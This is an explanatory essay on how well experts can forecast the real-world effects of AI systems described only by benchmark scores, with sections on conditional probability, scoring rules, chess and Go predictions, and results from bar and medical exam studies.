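# How well experts forecast the effects of AI systems described only by benchmark scores

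## What is an expert being asked when an AI system is described only by a score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. There are benchmarks for mathematics, programming, hacking, biology and much else. People who want to know how AI will affect jobs, science or public safety now ask experts what would happen if a future system reached a given score. The experts never see the system, which may not exist yet.

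A conditional forecast is a probability or quantity that a forecaster gives while assuming that something, called the condition, is true. An unconditional forecast has to allow for every way the future might go, each weighted by its probability. Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting such forecasts from people.

In a typical example, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*) showed cybersecurity experts a task from Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, and told them to assume that it was the hardest task a certain AI model could solve. The experts then estimated the probability that criminals using the model would succeed in creating malware. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set an ambitious goal for such work in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They want to be able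 to say that if a model scores above some level, we can be 90% confident that the expected yearly damage will exceed a billion dollars.

### What a score reports

A score is usually the share of tasks that a system solved. CORE-Bench v1.1, for instance, has 39 tasks. In each, an AI agent (a model that works through a job by itself, running programs as it goes) receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun the analysis and answer questions about the results. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that several agents scored 97.4%, or 38 of the 39 tasks. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best systems score so close to the top that their scores no longer distinguish them.

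Agents with the same score can still differ in cost. One agent that scored 97.4% cost roughly 60% less to run than another with that score. The scaffold, the software that provides a model's tools and manages its steps, matters even more. GPT-5.4 solved 51% of the CORE-Bench tasks in one scaffold and 95% in another.

An average score also doesn't show how consistent a system is. For example, two agents could both score 80% on ten tasks, one by solving the same eight every time and always failing the other two, and the other by solving each of the ten on four tries out of five. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency by computing (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the success rate on that task, and averaging over the tasks. The first agent gets 1 and the second 0.36. A manager could give the first agent the eight kinds of work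 it can do and mostly stop checking, but would have to check everything the second did. Rabanser and colleagues also point out that an average doesn't distinguish a formatting error from a deleted file.

A score also depends on how the test was run. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that was given the same mathematics test twice. It scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens (word fragments) per response and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024, because the lower limit cut off almost every response before the model reached its answer. Few cases are so extreme, but *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that runs such tests, cites a developer that found a gap of 23 percentage points between two ways of connecting to its own model. The AI company Anthropic once found that as many as 6% of tasks in a test failed because of faults in the computing set-up, most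 of them unrelated to the model's ability.

CORE-Bench scores also measure agents working alone. They don't measure how much access to an AI system improves people's performance on a task, which is usually called uplift. To measure uplift, Nadgir and colleagues had to run a randomised trial, which assigns people or tasks by chance to have AI access or not, so that the difference in results measures the effect of access. Five people reproduced results from 20 papers, each making half of their attempts with an agent and half without.

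A score also depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose. If a benchmark has few questions at some level of difficulty, a model can improve a lot at that level while its score barely moves. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) calls this a coverage gap. The problem reflects an older worry from psychological testing about construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) explains as whether a test measures what its makers intend it to measure.

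The description "a model scores 90%" fits many systems, which can differ in price and consistency. An expert who answers the question has assumed one of them, probably without noticing, and another expert may have assumed a different one.

### From score to effect

In general, the expert is asked how likely outcome Y is if a model scores X on test T by date D. The definition of Y can settle the answer regardless of what AI can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster Dan Mayland examines a question on whether AI will help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. He read "solved" to mean that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has accepted the solution. Its rules require at least two years to pass after publication, so the answer can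 still be no two years after a correct proof is published. Mayland remarks that if the wording is loose, a hundred people may end up forecasting a hundred different questions.

Suppose the wording is tight. The expert still has three steps to take.

1. **From score to ability.** A model has scored X on a programming test. Can it also do a programmer's work, in a company's own tangled code and on vague instructions?
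2. **From ability to practical use.** Somebody has to get access to the model, pay for it and trust it, and the law has to allow the use. Mayland compares this to a battery, in which capability charges up quickly and then discharges into the world at a slower pace. He had self-driving taxis in mind, which must win over one city and one regulator after another.
3. **From use to effect.** Companies that use the model might dismiss programmers. They might also keep them and write more software.

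The inference gap is the distance between what a test measures and the real-world effect the expert has to forecast. Murray, Barrett and colleagues quote a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) that writes the steps as a product for harmful uses. It multiplies the probability that a capability exists by the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and by the probability that harm follows if someone does. With invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, the product is 0.04, or 4%. An expert who is right about the first two probabilities but puts the third at 0.3 will answer 12%.

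The product covers only outcomes brought about with AI, and most outcomes worth asking about can also happen without it. Criminals wrote malware long before language models existed. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues therefore gave their experts a baseline, a 25% chance that the criminals would succeed unaided, so that the estimates could show what the model added. They also told the experts to assume the criminals had access to the model. This assumption removes much of the second step and makes the question easier to answer, but it also means that the answer is not the probability of an attack.

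### Conditional probability

Write S for "the score is reached" and Y for the outcome. The conditional probability of Y given S, written P(Y|S), is the share of the probability of S that also has Y in it:

P(Y|S) = P(Y and S) / P(S)

A less formal way to think of it is to set aside every future in which the score is not reached, and to ask how often Y happens in those that remain. The law of total probability then ties the conditional forecasts to the unconditional one:

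P(Y) = P(Y|S) P(S) + P(Y|not S) P(not S)

The numbers in this example are invented. Let S be the event that some model scores at least 90% on a programming benchmark by the end of 2028, and let Y be the event that the number of programmers employed in a certain country falls by at least a tenth by the end of 2030. An economist gives S a 60% chance. She gives Y a 30% chance if S happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Her unconditional forecast for Y should then be 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.22, or 22%.

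If she had said 35% when someone asked her about Y directly, her forecasts would lack coherence, meaning they would not fit together under the rules of probability. P(Y) is a weighted average of 30% and 10%, so it has to lie between them whatever value she gives P(S). Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, treats such a mismatch as useful information. In the paper's example, an expert starts at 10% for some event, thinks through one related question in both directions, and arrives at 13%, having learned something from the exercise.

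The gap between 30% and 10% may reflect things other than the model's effect on programmers' jobs. A future in which a model reaches 90% by 2028 is probably also one with heavy investment in AI and companies eager to use it, and both would eliminate programming jobs through other systems too. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), an announcement by the forecasting platform Metaculus, likewise notes that one event may cause the other or a single factor may cause both. One could tell the economist to hold everything else equal, but then her forecast could never be checked, because that world will never occur.

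### Grading a forecast

The most common measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the economist says 30% and Y happens, she scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If Y does not happen, she scores 0.09. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

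The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p but reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), which is zero only at q = p, so reporting a higher or lower probability than she believes makes her expected score worse.

Another common grade, the log score, uses only the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. The choice between the log and Brier scores can matter when there are more than two possible results. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) gives the example of a football match on which the Brier score favours someone who gave the actual result 50% over someone who gave it 55%, because of how they spread the remaining probability over the other results.

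Many questions are about a quantity instead, such as the percentage by which employment will fall. The forecaster then usually gives a median, which they think the true value is equally likely to be above or below, and a 10th to 90th percentile range, which they think has an 80% chance of containing the true value. A forecaster is well calibrated if their 80% ranges contain the true value about 80% of the time, but those ranges can still be too wide to be useful. According to *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024), the standard aim is to give the narrowest ranges that are still calibrated.

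*Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* sets out the interval score, which turns that aim into a number. The score is the width of the range, plus a penalty if the true figure falls outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the size of the miss. Suppose the economist's range for the fall in employment is 2% to 12%. If the true figure is 7%, she scores 10, the width of the range. If it is 15%, she has missed by 3 points and scores 10 + 30 = 40, the same as if she had given a range 40 points wide that contained the true figure.

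The range in a published survey chart may show how much experts differ from one another, rather than how unsure each one is. For example, a chart in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which presents a long-running panel on the future of AI, gives the 10th to 90th percentiles of the experts' medians. If all the experts gave the same median, this range would have no width, even if each of them were very unsure.

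A conditional forecast, P(Y|S), also can't be graded if the score is never reached, because nobody can find out what would have followed. Metaculus asks for one forecast in case the condition is met and another in case it isn't, and scores only the one that applies. If ten questions each have a 20% chance of their condition being met, on average only two of the forecasts that assume the score is reached will be graded.

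*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) states formally that a strictly proper scoring rule, applied to conditional forecasts, is guaranteed to single out the correct answer only for conditions that have some chance of occurring. If the condition is possible but unlikely, the incentive to forecast carefully is still weak. A forecaster who sees a 2% chance that a system will reach the given score expects only a fiftieth of the usual penalty for a careless answer about that system's effects.

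Other problems further reduce the number of graded cases. Developers tend to replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, as Nadgir and colleagues describe, so the test named in the question may have fallen out of use by date D. If it is still in use, people may disagree about whether a score reached with an unusual scaffold counts. Y also needs time to happen, and someone has to measure it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues complain of a shortage of data on harms traceable to AI.

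Luck is hard to tell from skill with only a handful of cases. If the true chance of Y is 30%, a forecaster who says 50% will score better than one who says 30% whenever Y happens, which is on about three questions in ten.

### Three skills, and who has them

The law of total probability helps separate abilities that people often confuse. Predicting the score means estimating P(S) well, and it helps to know about research trends, computing power and funding. Predicting the effects of a system with that score means estimating P(Y|S) well, which requires knowledge of workplaces, laboratories or criminal gangs. Calibration, or knowing how unsure to be, is a third ability, and a person can have it without much knowledge of either kind.

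A good record on unconditional forecasts does not show which of these a person has. The economist's unconditional forecast for Y was 22%. A colleague thinks the score has only a 20% chance of being reached, but that Y is 70% likely if it is and, as she also thinks, 10% likely if it is not. His unconditional forecast is 0.70 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80, which is also 22%. The two will get the same grade on Y whatever happens to programmers' jobs, although one expects a much larger effect from the model than the other. Telling them apart requires their forecasts of Y conditional on the score, which can be graded only if the score is reached.

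People called experts have quite different mixes of these skills. Subject specialists know the field in which the effect would occur. For the malware question they are cybersecurity experts, and for the epidemics survey discussed later they are biologists. AI researchers know the systems, and economists know how technologies have spread and affected wages and output. The LEAP panel has 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy.

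It also has 60 superforecasters, generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Some finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and the company Good Judgment certified the others based on their results in its own contests. They earned that record on geopolitical questions, which are numerous and resolve fairly soon. Molly thinks such forecasters often do better than specialists because they are better at putting numbers to the little they know, just as farmers do not seem to beat traders at trading crop futures.

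An economist may have no idea whether a model can reach 90% on a programming test by 2028. She doesn't need to predict this if she is told to assume the model reaches that score, which is perhaps the best reason to ask the question this way.

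## What did people expect to follow when computers mastered chess and Go?

Long before language models had benchmarks, people asked what would follow if a machine beat the world chess champion. Later they asked the same about Go, a Chinese board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Winning a match is a clearer condition than most test scores because hardly anyone disputes the result. Machines beat the best human players at both games years ago, so we can now grade forecasts of when it would happen separately from forecasts of what it would mean.

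### When a machine would win at chess

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America, which he had written with fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell. It was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). They predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics admired. They also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of qualitative statements. As evidence, they said that one program found proofs of theorems, another played decent checkers, and several played chess at a basic level (extracts in Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020).

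A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after their deadline. The mathematician Richard Bellman had been sarcastic about the speech from the start. Bellman (1958), *Letter to the Editor*, offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions.

In the late 1980s, some experts underestimated chess computers and others expected progress too soon. In January 1988 a reporter asked Garry Kasparov, then world champion, whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000. He answered "No way", as Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) recall. Their own machine, Deep Thought, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year. Asked in 1989 whether a computer would ever be world champion, Kasparov still said "Ridiculous!", according to Chess History's *Chess and Computers*. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon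 University, was too optimistic. *'Deep Thought' in chess*, a newspaper column of February 1989, reports that he confidently predicted a machine stronger than Kasparov within three years.

In the same year, David Levy and Monty Newborn, who wrote books on computer chess, asked 43 computer scientists and strong players at a tournament in Edmonton when a program would be able to beat the world champion. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an internet discussion, includes some of their answers and an earlier forecast that Levy made by extending the trend in programs' playing strength.

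| Forecast | Made in | Year given | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, from the trend in ratings | 1986 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, builder of Deep Thought | 1989 | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Larry Kaufman | 1989 | 1995 | 2 years early |
| Robert Hyatt, author of a rival program | 1989 | 2000 | 3 years late |
| Median of the 43 | 1989 | about 2000 | 3 years late |
| Mean, leaving out "never" | 1989 | 2005 | 8 years late |
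| Levy, his own answer | 1989 | 2014 | 17 years late |
| David Cahlander | 1989 | never | |
| Hyatt, revised | 1993 | 2010–2020 | 13–23 years late |

The median was a good forecast. Levy, oddly, made two forecasts that were two decades apart. His graph of ratings from 1967 to 1985 pointed to 1994, but he gave the later date when someone asked him for a year. The graph's date was much closer to the actual year.

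Hyatt knew more about computer chess than almost anyone, yet his revised forecast was worse than his original one. He had spent a couple of years on the isolated passed pawn, which no enemy pawn can stop and no friendly pawn can protect. Such a pawn sometimes wins the game and sometimes is lost. Hyatt could usually tell which at a glance, but his program couldn't, because the answer lay further ahead than it could search. He concluded that programs already searched well enough but lacked chess knowledge, which would take until 2010 or later to supply. Four years after he made this forecast, a machine won with much more search.

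Even a year's notice wasn't enough for some. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, told his introductory class in 1996 that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best humans. He admitted as much the following May, in McDermott (1997), *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*

### What a chess champion would have to be

Simon and Newell based their date on a theory of how people solve problems. They believed they had found the elements of human problem solving in heuristics, rules of thumb that pick out the few possibilities worth examining. Computers could follow such rules too, so they saw chess as one application among many and expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future."

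Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). He speculated that no program built only for chess would be able to beat everyone. A program that could would be generally intelligent and as moody as a person. If asked to play, it might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov, was a direct test of this. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, each of which allows about 35 replies, and so on, so the possible continuations form a branching tree. In outline, the machine searched this tree many moves deep, skipping branches that could not change its choice. It scored the position at the end of each line with a formula that counted material (a pawn is worth 1, a rook 5, a queen 9) and adjusted for factors such as king safety. It then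 worked backwards, assuming that each side would choose its best move, and played the move with the best guaranteed result. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a company history, gives its speed as 200 million positions a second. Kasparov beat it 4–2 in February 1996. IBM then improved the formula and hired more grandmasters as advisers, and Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997 by 3.5–2.5.

Hofstadter had predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, writing in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* after Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, called this prediction thoroughly disproved. He noted that the machine couldn't even say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, which the rules make impossible. But he thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense,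 because Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game to work out where his opponent was weak. A year later that was no longer enough to win, but Davis had allowed for this and held that the power of abstraction would still matter.

Hofstadter conceded that chess didn't require thought but kept his view of intelligence. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told a reporter in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, and explained that one can bypass deep thinking in chess just as one can fly without flapping wings. McDermott used the same comparison to argue against people who said that Deep Blue did no thinking, since an aeroplane really does fly without flapping its wings. He thought any intelligent process, including the one in a grandmaster's brain, would look blind if one could see its parts. He did consider Deep Blue unintelligent, but because it could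 do only one thing.

Simon, interviewed for the same newspaper report, said he had not understood in 1957 that brute force would let computers match the champions. He still considered Deep Blue a thinker, because it did some selecting as well as a lot of searching.

### What followed from Deep Blue

Deep Blue itself went to the Smithsonian, but IBM claims in its company history that the machine had a long legacy in drug discovery, financial modelling and data mining. IBM had a reason to overstate this a little, since it sold the machines. Those fields mainly gained experience in making many processors work on one problem at once. That experience is useful but has little to do with chess, and drug researchers would have wanted faster computers even if Kasparov had won.

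John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought the pursuit of victory had set back research. A Soviet mathematician had called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly. In McCarthy (1997), *AI as Sport*, he complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies.

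McCarthy had in mind three abilities that chess programmers had abandoned or never developed. Early programs discarded unpromising moves without examining them, as people do, but they sometimes discarded good ones, and around 1969 programmers found that examining every move worked better. An early Soviet program could recognise a move as similar to one that had already failed in a parallel position. Programmers dropped this too, so later programs rejected the same bad moves millions of times. And nobody had worked out how to make a program divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and analyse each before combining them. McCarthy suggested imagining chess on a board 8 squares by 32, which people would play almost as well as ordinary chess but programs of the 1997 kind would play badly. So chess programs' scores had risen for decades while research on the abilities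 people hoped those scores reflected had mostly stopped.

McCarthy also made the best forecast of the consequences. In a draft of June 1989, *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, he correctly thought it plausible that a program, probably on special hardware, would be able to beat the world champion within ten years. He expected people to go on playing and watching human chess, because horses and bicycles had not ended foot races. He also expected players to train with programs and spectators to use them to follow the games. All of this happened. Kasparov's 2018 essay, *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, noted that a phone app may now be stronger than Deep Blue and that Magnus Carlsen had nevertheless just defended the human title. According to IBM's history, computer training helped India produce many strong players. McCarthy wrongly guessed that programmers would lose interest in raising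 ratings much beyond 3,000.

His successful forecasts were about what people enjoy and what they would do with a strong chess program. Other sports and inventions had already given him some basis for judging these things, so he did not need a theory of intelligence.

### Go: a hundred years, and then nineteen

A year before Deep Blue won, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo suggested that Go might be the "new arbitrary measure" of machine intelligence once computers had mastered chess. Two months after the match, the science writer George Johnson discussed Go in the New York Times article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). He quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who liked the game, as saying "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", and perhaps longer. Johnson himself wrote that when or if a machine beat a human champion, AI would be "truly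 beginning to become as good as the real thing".

There were good reasons to be pessimistic about computer Go. A Go player has about 200 possible moves in a typical position, compared with 35 in chess. A chess program that skips irrelevant branches must examine 50 or 60 billion positions to look fourteen moves ahead, counting both players' moves. Deep Blue would need about five minutes to do this. Looking equally far ahead in Go means examining around ten thousand trillion positions, and a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half for one move.

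It would then be poor at judging the positions it reached. In chess, counting pieces is a good guide to who is winning, but in Go all stones are alike, and a single move can turn a large territory into a large loss. Experts judge by recognising patterns, for instance by sensing whether a group of stones is "alive" (safe from capture) or "dead". David Fotland had tried to write this skill into his program, The Many Faces of Go, which contained some 1,100 patterns and about 200 strategic ideas. A beginner could overtake such programs within months. Fotland called brute force worthless and said, "You have to make a program play smart like a person." McCarthy took a similar view, writing that the ability to divide up a position was "absolutely necessary for Go". According to The Kurzweil Library's *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* (2002), Fotland still expected that we would learn more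 from a strong Go program than we had from chess about making computers think like people.

The first real progress came from a method that didn't draw on human play, now called Monte Carlo tree search, which the French programmer Rémi Coulom described in 2006. To judge a position, the program plays it out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves, counts the wins, and gives more time to the moves that do well. In March 2013 Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida, a five-time Japanese champion, as Wei reports in *Notch one more for computers*, though it had a four-stone head start, according to MetaFilter's *the machinery that was built up for computer chess is pretty useless*. An article excerpted in Hot Air's *The mystery of Go, the ancient game that computers still can't win* (2014) called expert-level Go one of AI's "greatest unsolved riddles". Coulom told *Wired*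 that year that reaching that level might take another ten years, but added that he didn't like to make predictions.

It took less than two. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016, nineteen years after Hut's estimate of a century, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe how AlphaGo works in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. They first trained a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting millions of numerical settings, to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from games between strong human players, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. A second network learned from such games to estimate who would win from a given position. During play, the first network suggested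 a few moves to consider, the second helped evaluate the resulting positions, and a Monte Carlo search combined the two. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

Fotland was therefore right that Go needed something like a player's eye for patterns. He and others had assumed that programmers would have to understand this skill to write it into a program, but AlphaGo's programmers didn't have to. In his 1997 essay, McDermott had mentioned neural networks only as one technique among several "that appears to work some of the time".

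Johnson's interpretation is harder to grade, because he didn't say what would count as "the real thing". If he meant a general intelligence, he was wrong, because AlphaGo could only play Go. Later Go programs still lacked some of a human player's understanding of the game. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to find weaknesses in KataGo, a program stronger than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, often by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding it. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. An amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick and beat a KataGo-based program in 14 games out of 15. The trick exploited a weakness in judging whether a group of stones is alive, a skill that Johnson's experts had thought a machine must acquire before it could win.

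### Human abilities for human tasks

Most of the failed interpretations are based on the argument that because people need some broad ability to play chess or Go at champion level, a machine that plays at that level must have the same ability.

The conclusion can be false even if the first premise is true. In people, abilities occur together. Anybody who can beat a grandmaster can also hold a conversation, learn a new card game and answer Davis's question about the bishop, so you can infer a great deal about a person from a chess title. But that evidence comes only from humans, and in 1979 nobody had a sample of champion-level machines from which to learn what else such machines can do.

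The same assumption affects when people expect a computer to win, as well as what they expect to follow. Someone who thinks that Go requires general intelligence, and that general intelligence is a century away, will forecast a late victory and enormous consequences, as Johnson's article did. Simon also thought that chess required humanlike problem solving, but he believed he had nearly explained it, so he forecast an early victory and enormous consequences.

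It also follows that an early victory should lower one's expectations of what it means. Here is an example with invented numbers. In 1997 a forecaster is 80% sure that winning at Go requires general intelligence. If it does, she gives a machine only a 2% chance of winning by 2016. If some narrower method would do, she gives it a 30% chance. In 2016 a machine wins. The probability that Go required general intelligence after all is now

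(0.80 × 0.02) / (0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.30) = 0.016 / 0.076 ≈ 0.21

or 21%. Her answer to "what would a win at Go mean?" should have depended on when the win came, and a question that leaves out the date invites her to imagine the distant future in which she expected it.

A machine can have large effects without thinking as people do, so some dismissals of Deep Blue went too far. Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* recounts that Hofstadter dismissed it because he learned nothing from it about how people play. The philosopher John Searle said in 1996 that it mattered no more than a pocket calculator, but pocket calculators did put people out of work. A program's methods may also have other uses, whether or not it thinks like a grandmaster.

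### The case that Go was a signal

The optimists about Go have a strong case on that second question. Deep Blue's chess formula was of no use outside chess, but AlphaGo's programmers had let a network learn the hard part, and learning could in principle be applied to other problems. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from random play, without any human games, and after three days beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaZero then used one learning method for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. It beat Stockfish, the leading conventional chess program, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Kasparov, who had lost to Deep Blue, wrote that this approach might be duplicated in any field where one can generate virtual knowledge.

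Mathematics has such fields. AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for faster ways to multiply tables of numbers as a one-player game, in which each move is a step in the calculation and fewer moves are better. For one kind of arithmetic, it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 tables using 47 multiplications, where the best known method had needed 49. AlphaProof (2024), which also built on AlphaZero, learned to write computer-checked proofs, and together with a geometry program it reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

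People also often cite AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Its connection to Go is looser. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists had already worked out by experiment, and it didn't play against itself or search a tree of moves. But it came from the same laboratory, which after Go believed in large neural networks and had the money and reputation to act on that belief.

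People who said in 2016 that learned systems would soon do surprising things in science were right, unlike those who dismissed AlphaGo as another Deep Blue. But "a machine has beaten the world champion" described Deep Blue's victory and AlphaGo's equally well, so the useful information was how AlphaGo had won. A forecaster in 1997 who was told only to assume a victory at Go could not have known whether it would come from a learning system or a much larger successor to Deep Blue, and the consequences would have been very different.

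### Which predictions people remember

Experts may have forecast better than the predictions above suggest, because those predictions are remembered partly for being wrong. "A hundred years" makes a good story, and the account that Wei reproduces attributes it to the *Times* article without mentioning that the words came from an astrophysicist whose interest in Go was a hobby. McCarthy's sensible 1989 draft has not been repeated in the same way.

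Choosing which forecasts to quote can also support opposite conclusions about experts. Conversable Economist concluded from the 1957 speech that the most imaginative experts may be so excited about progress that they understate the difficulties. It could have concluded the reverse from Hut's forecast. Someone could quote Hsu from the 1989 survey as evidence that experts expect progress too soon, or Cahlander as evidence that they underestimate it, although the median answer was off by three years. It helps that the whole sample was recorded, but the respondents had travelled to Edmonton for a computer chess tournament and are unlikely to have been typical of AI researchers or of chess players.

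Two studies looked at old AI predictions more systematically. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a collection of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made, and experts' dates were much like amateurs'. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), they and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name. They found that experts were generally overconfident and that explicit models were better than expert judgement, which fits the example of Levy and his graph. The larger collection is better evidence than a few anecdotes, but it includes only predictions that were published and later found. The five cases were chosen because they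 are famous, so they can illustrate how forecasts go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

The 2012 figures also concern dates. There is no comparable count for forecasts of consequences, mainly because so few people have stated them in a form that anyone could grade. Simon, for example, graded his own predictions in an email exchange with the philosopher William Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Rapaport asked him for the source of the chess prediction. Simon supplied it and added that he regarded all four of his 1957 predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again in the same position.

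## Did passing exams and coding tests have the effects that people expected?

Most Americans who want to practise law must pass a bar exam, so when language models began to pass professional exams in 2023, many people expected the professions to change soon. But examiners write these tests for humans, and people who pass them tend to have other abilities the job requires. The tests can therefore leave out much of what a lawyer or doctor does, such as getting a nervous client to tell the whole story.

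### The bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 scored 297 on the Uniform Bar Exam, high enough to pass in every jurisdiction, according to Tech Brew (2024). In Illinois Tech's *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, Michael Bommarito, one of the researchers who tested the models, said he hoped for a "force multiplier" that would bring legal services to people who couldn't afford a lawyer.

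In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) accepted GPT-4's score but disputed its ranking in the 90th percentile. That ranking came from a comparison with people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed in July, so the group was easier to beat. Martínez estimated the score's percentile among other groups of test-takers.

| Compared with | Percentile overall | Percentile on essays |
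|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | |
| July candidates | about 69th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 48th | 15th |

VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers reject this re-analysis. But the last row is the right one for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, since people who fail the exam don't become lawyers. The essays are also closer to a lawyer's daily writing than the multiple-choice questions that make up half the exam. An expert told to assume a model "in the top 10%" would have imagined a much better legal writer than GPT-4 was.

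Bommarito's forecast is hard to grade because he gave no date or number. Lawyers soon discovered that ChatGPT could invent cases, a weakness the bar exam had not tested because candidates never have to search for cases. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited some of these invented cases.

### Medical exams and patients

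Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Some people have proposed chatbots as a "new front door" to healthcare, which patients would consult before seeing a doctor. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this idea in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which somebody falls ill at home, and agreed on the best response to each using a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600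 answers from each of the four groups.

When the models received the full scenario and worked alone, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the best action about as often as the chatbot users did, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

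The conversations show why the models' knowledge often didn't reach participants' answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then did only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The chatbots offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and participants' final lists were 38.7% correct. The chatbots also made mistakes. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbots told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

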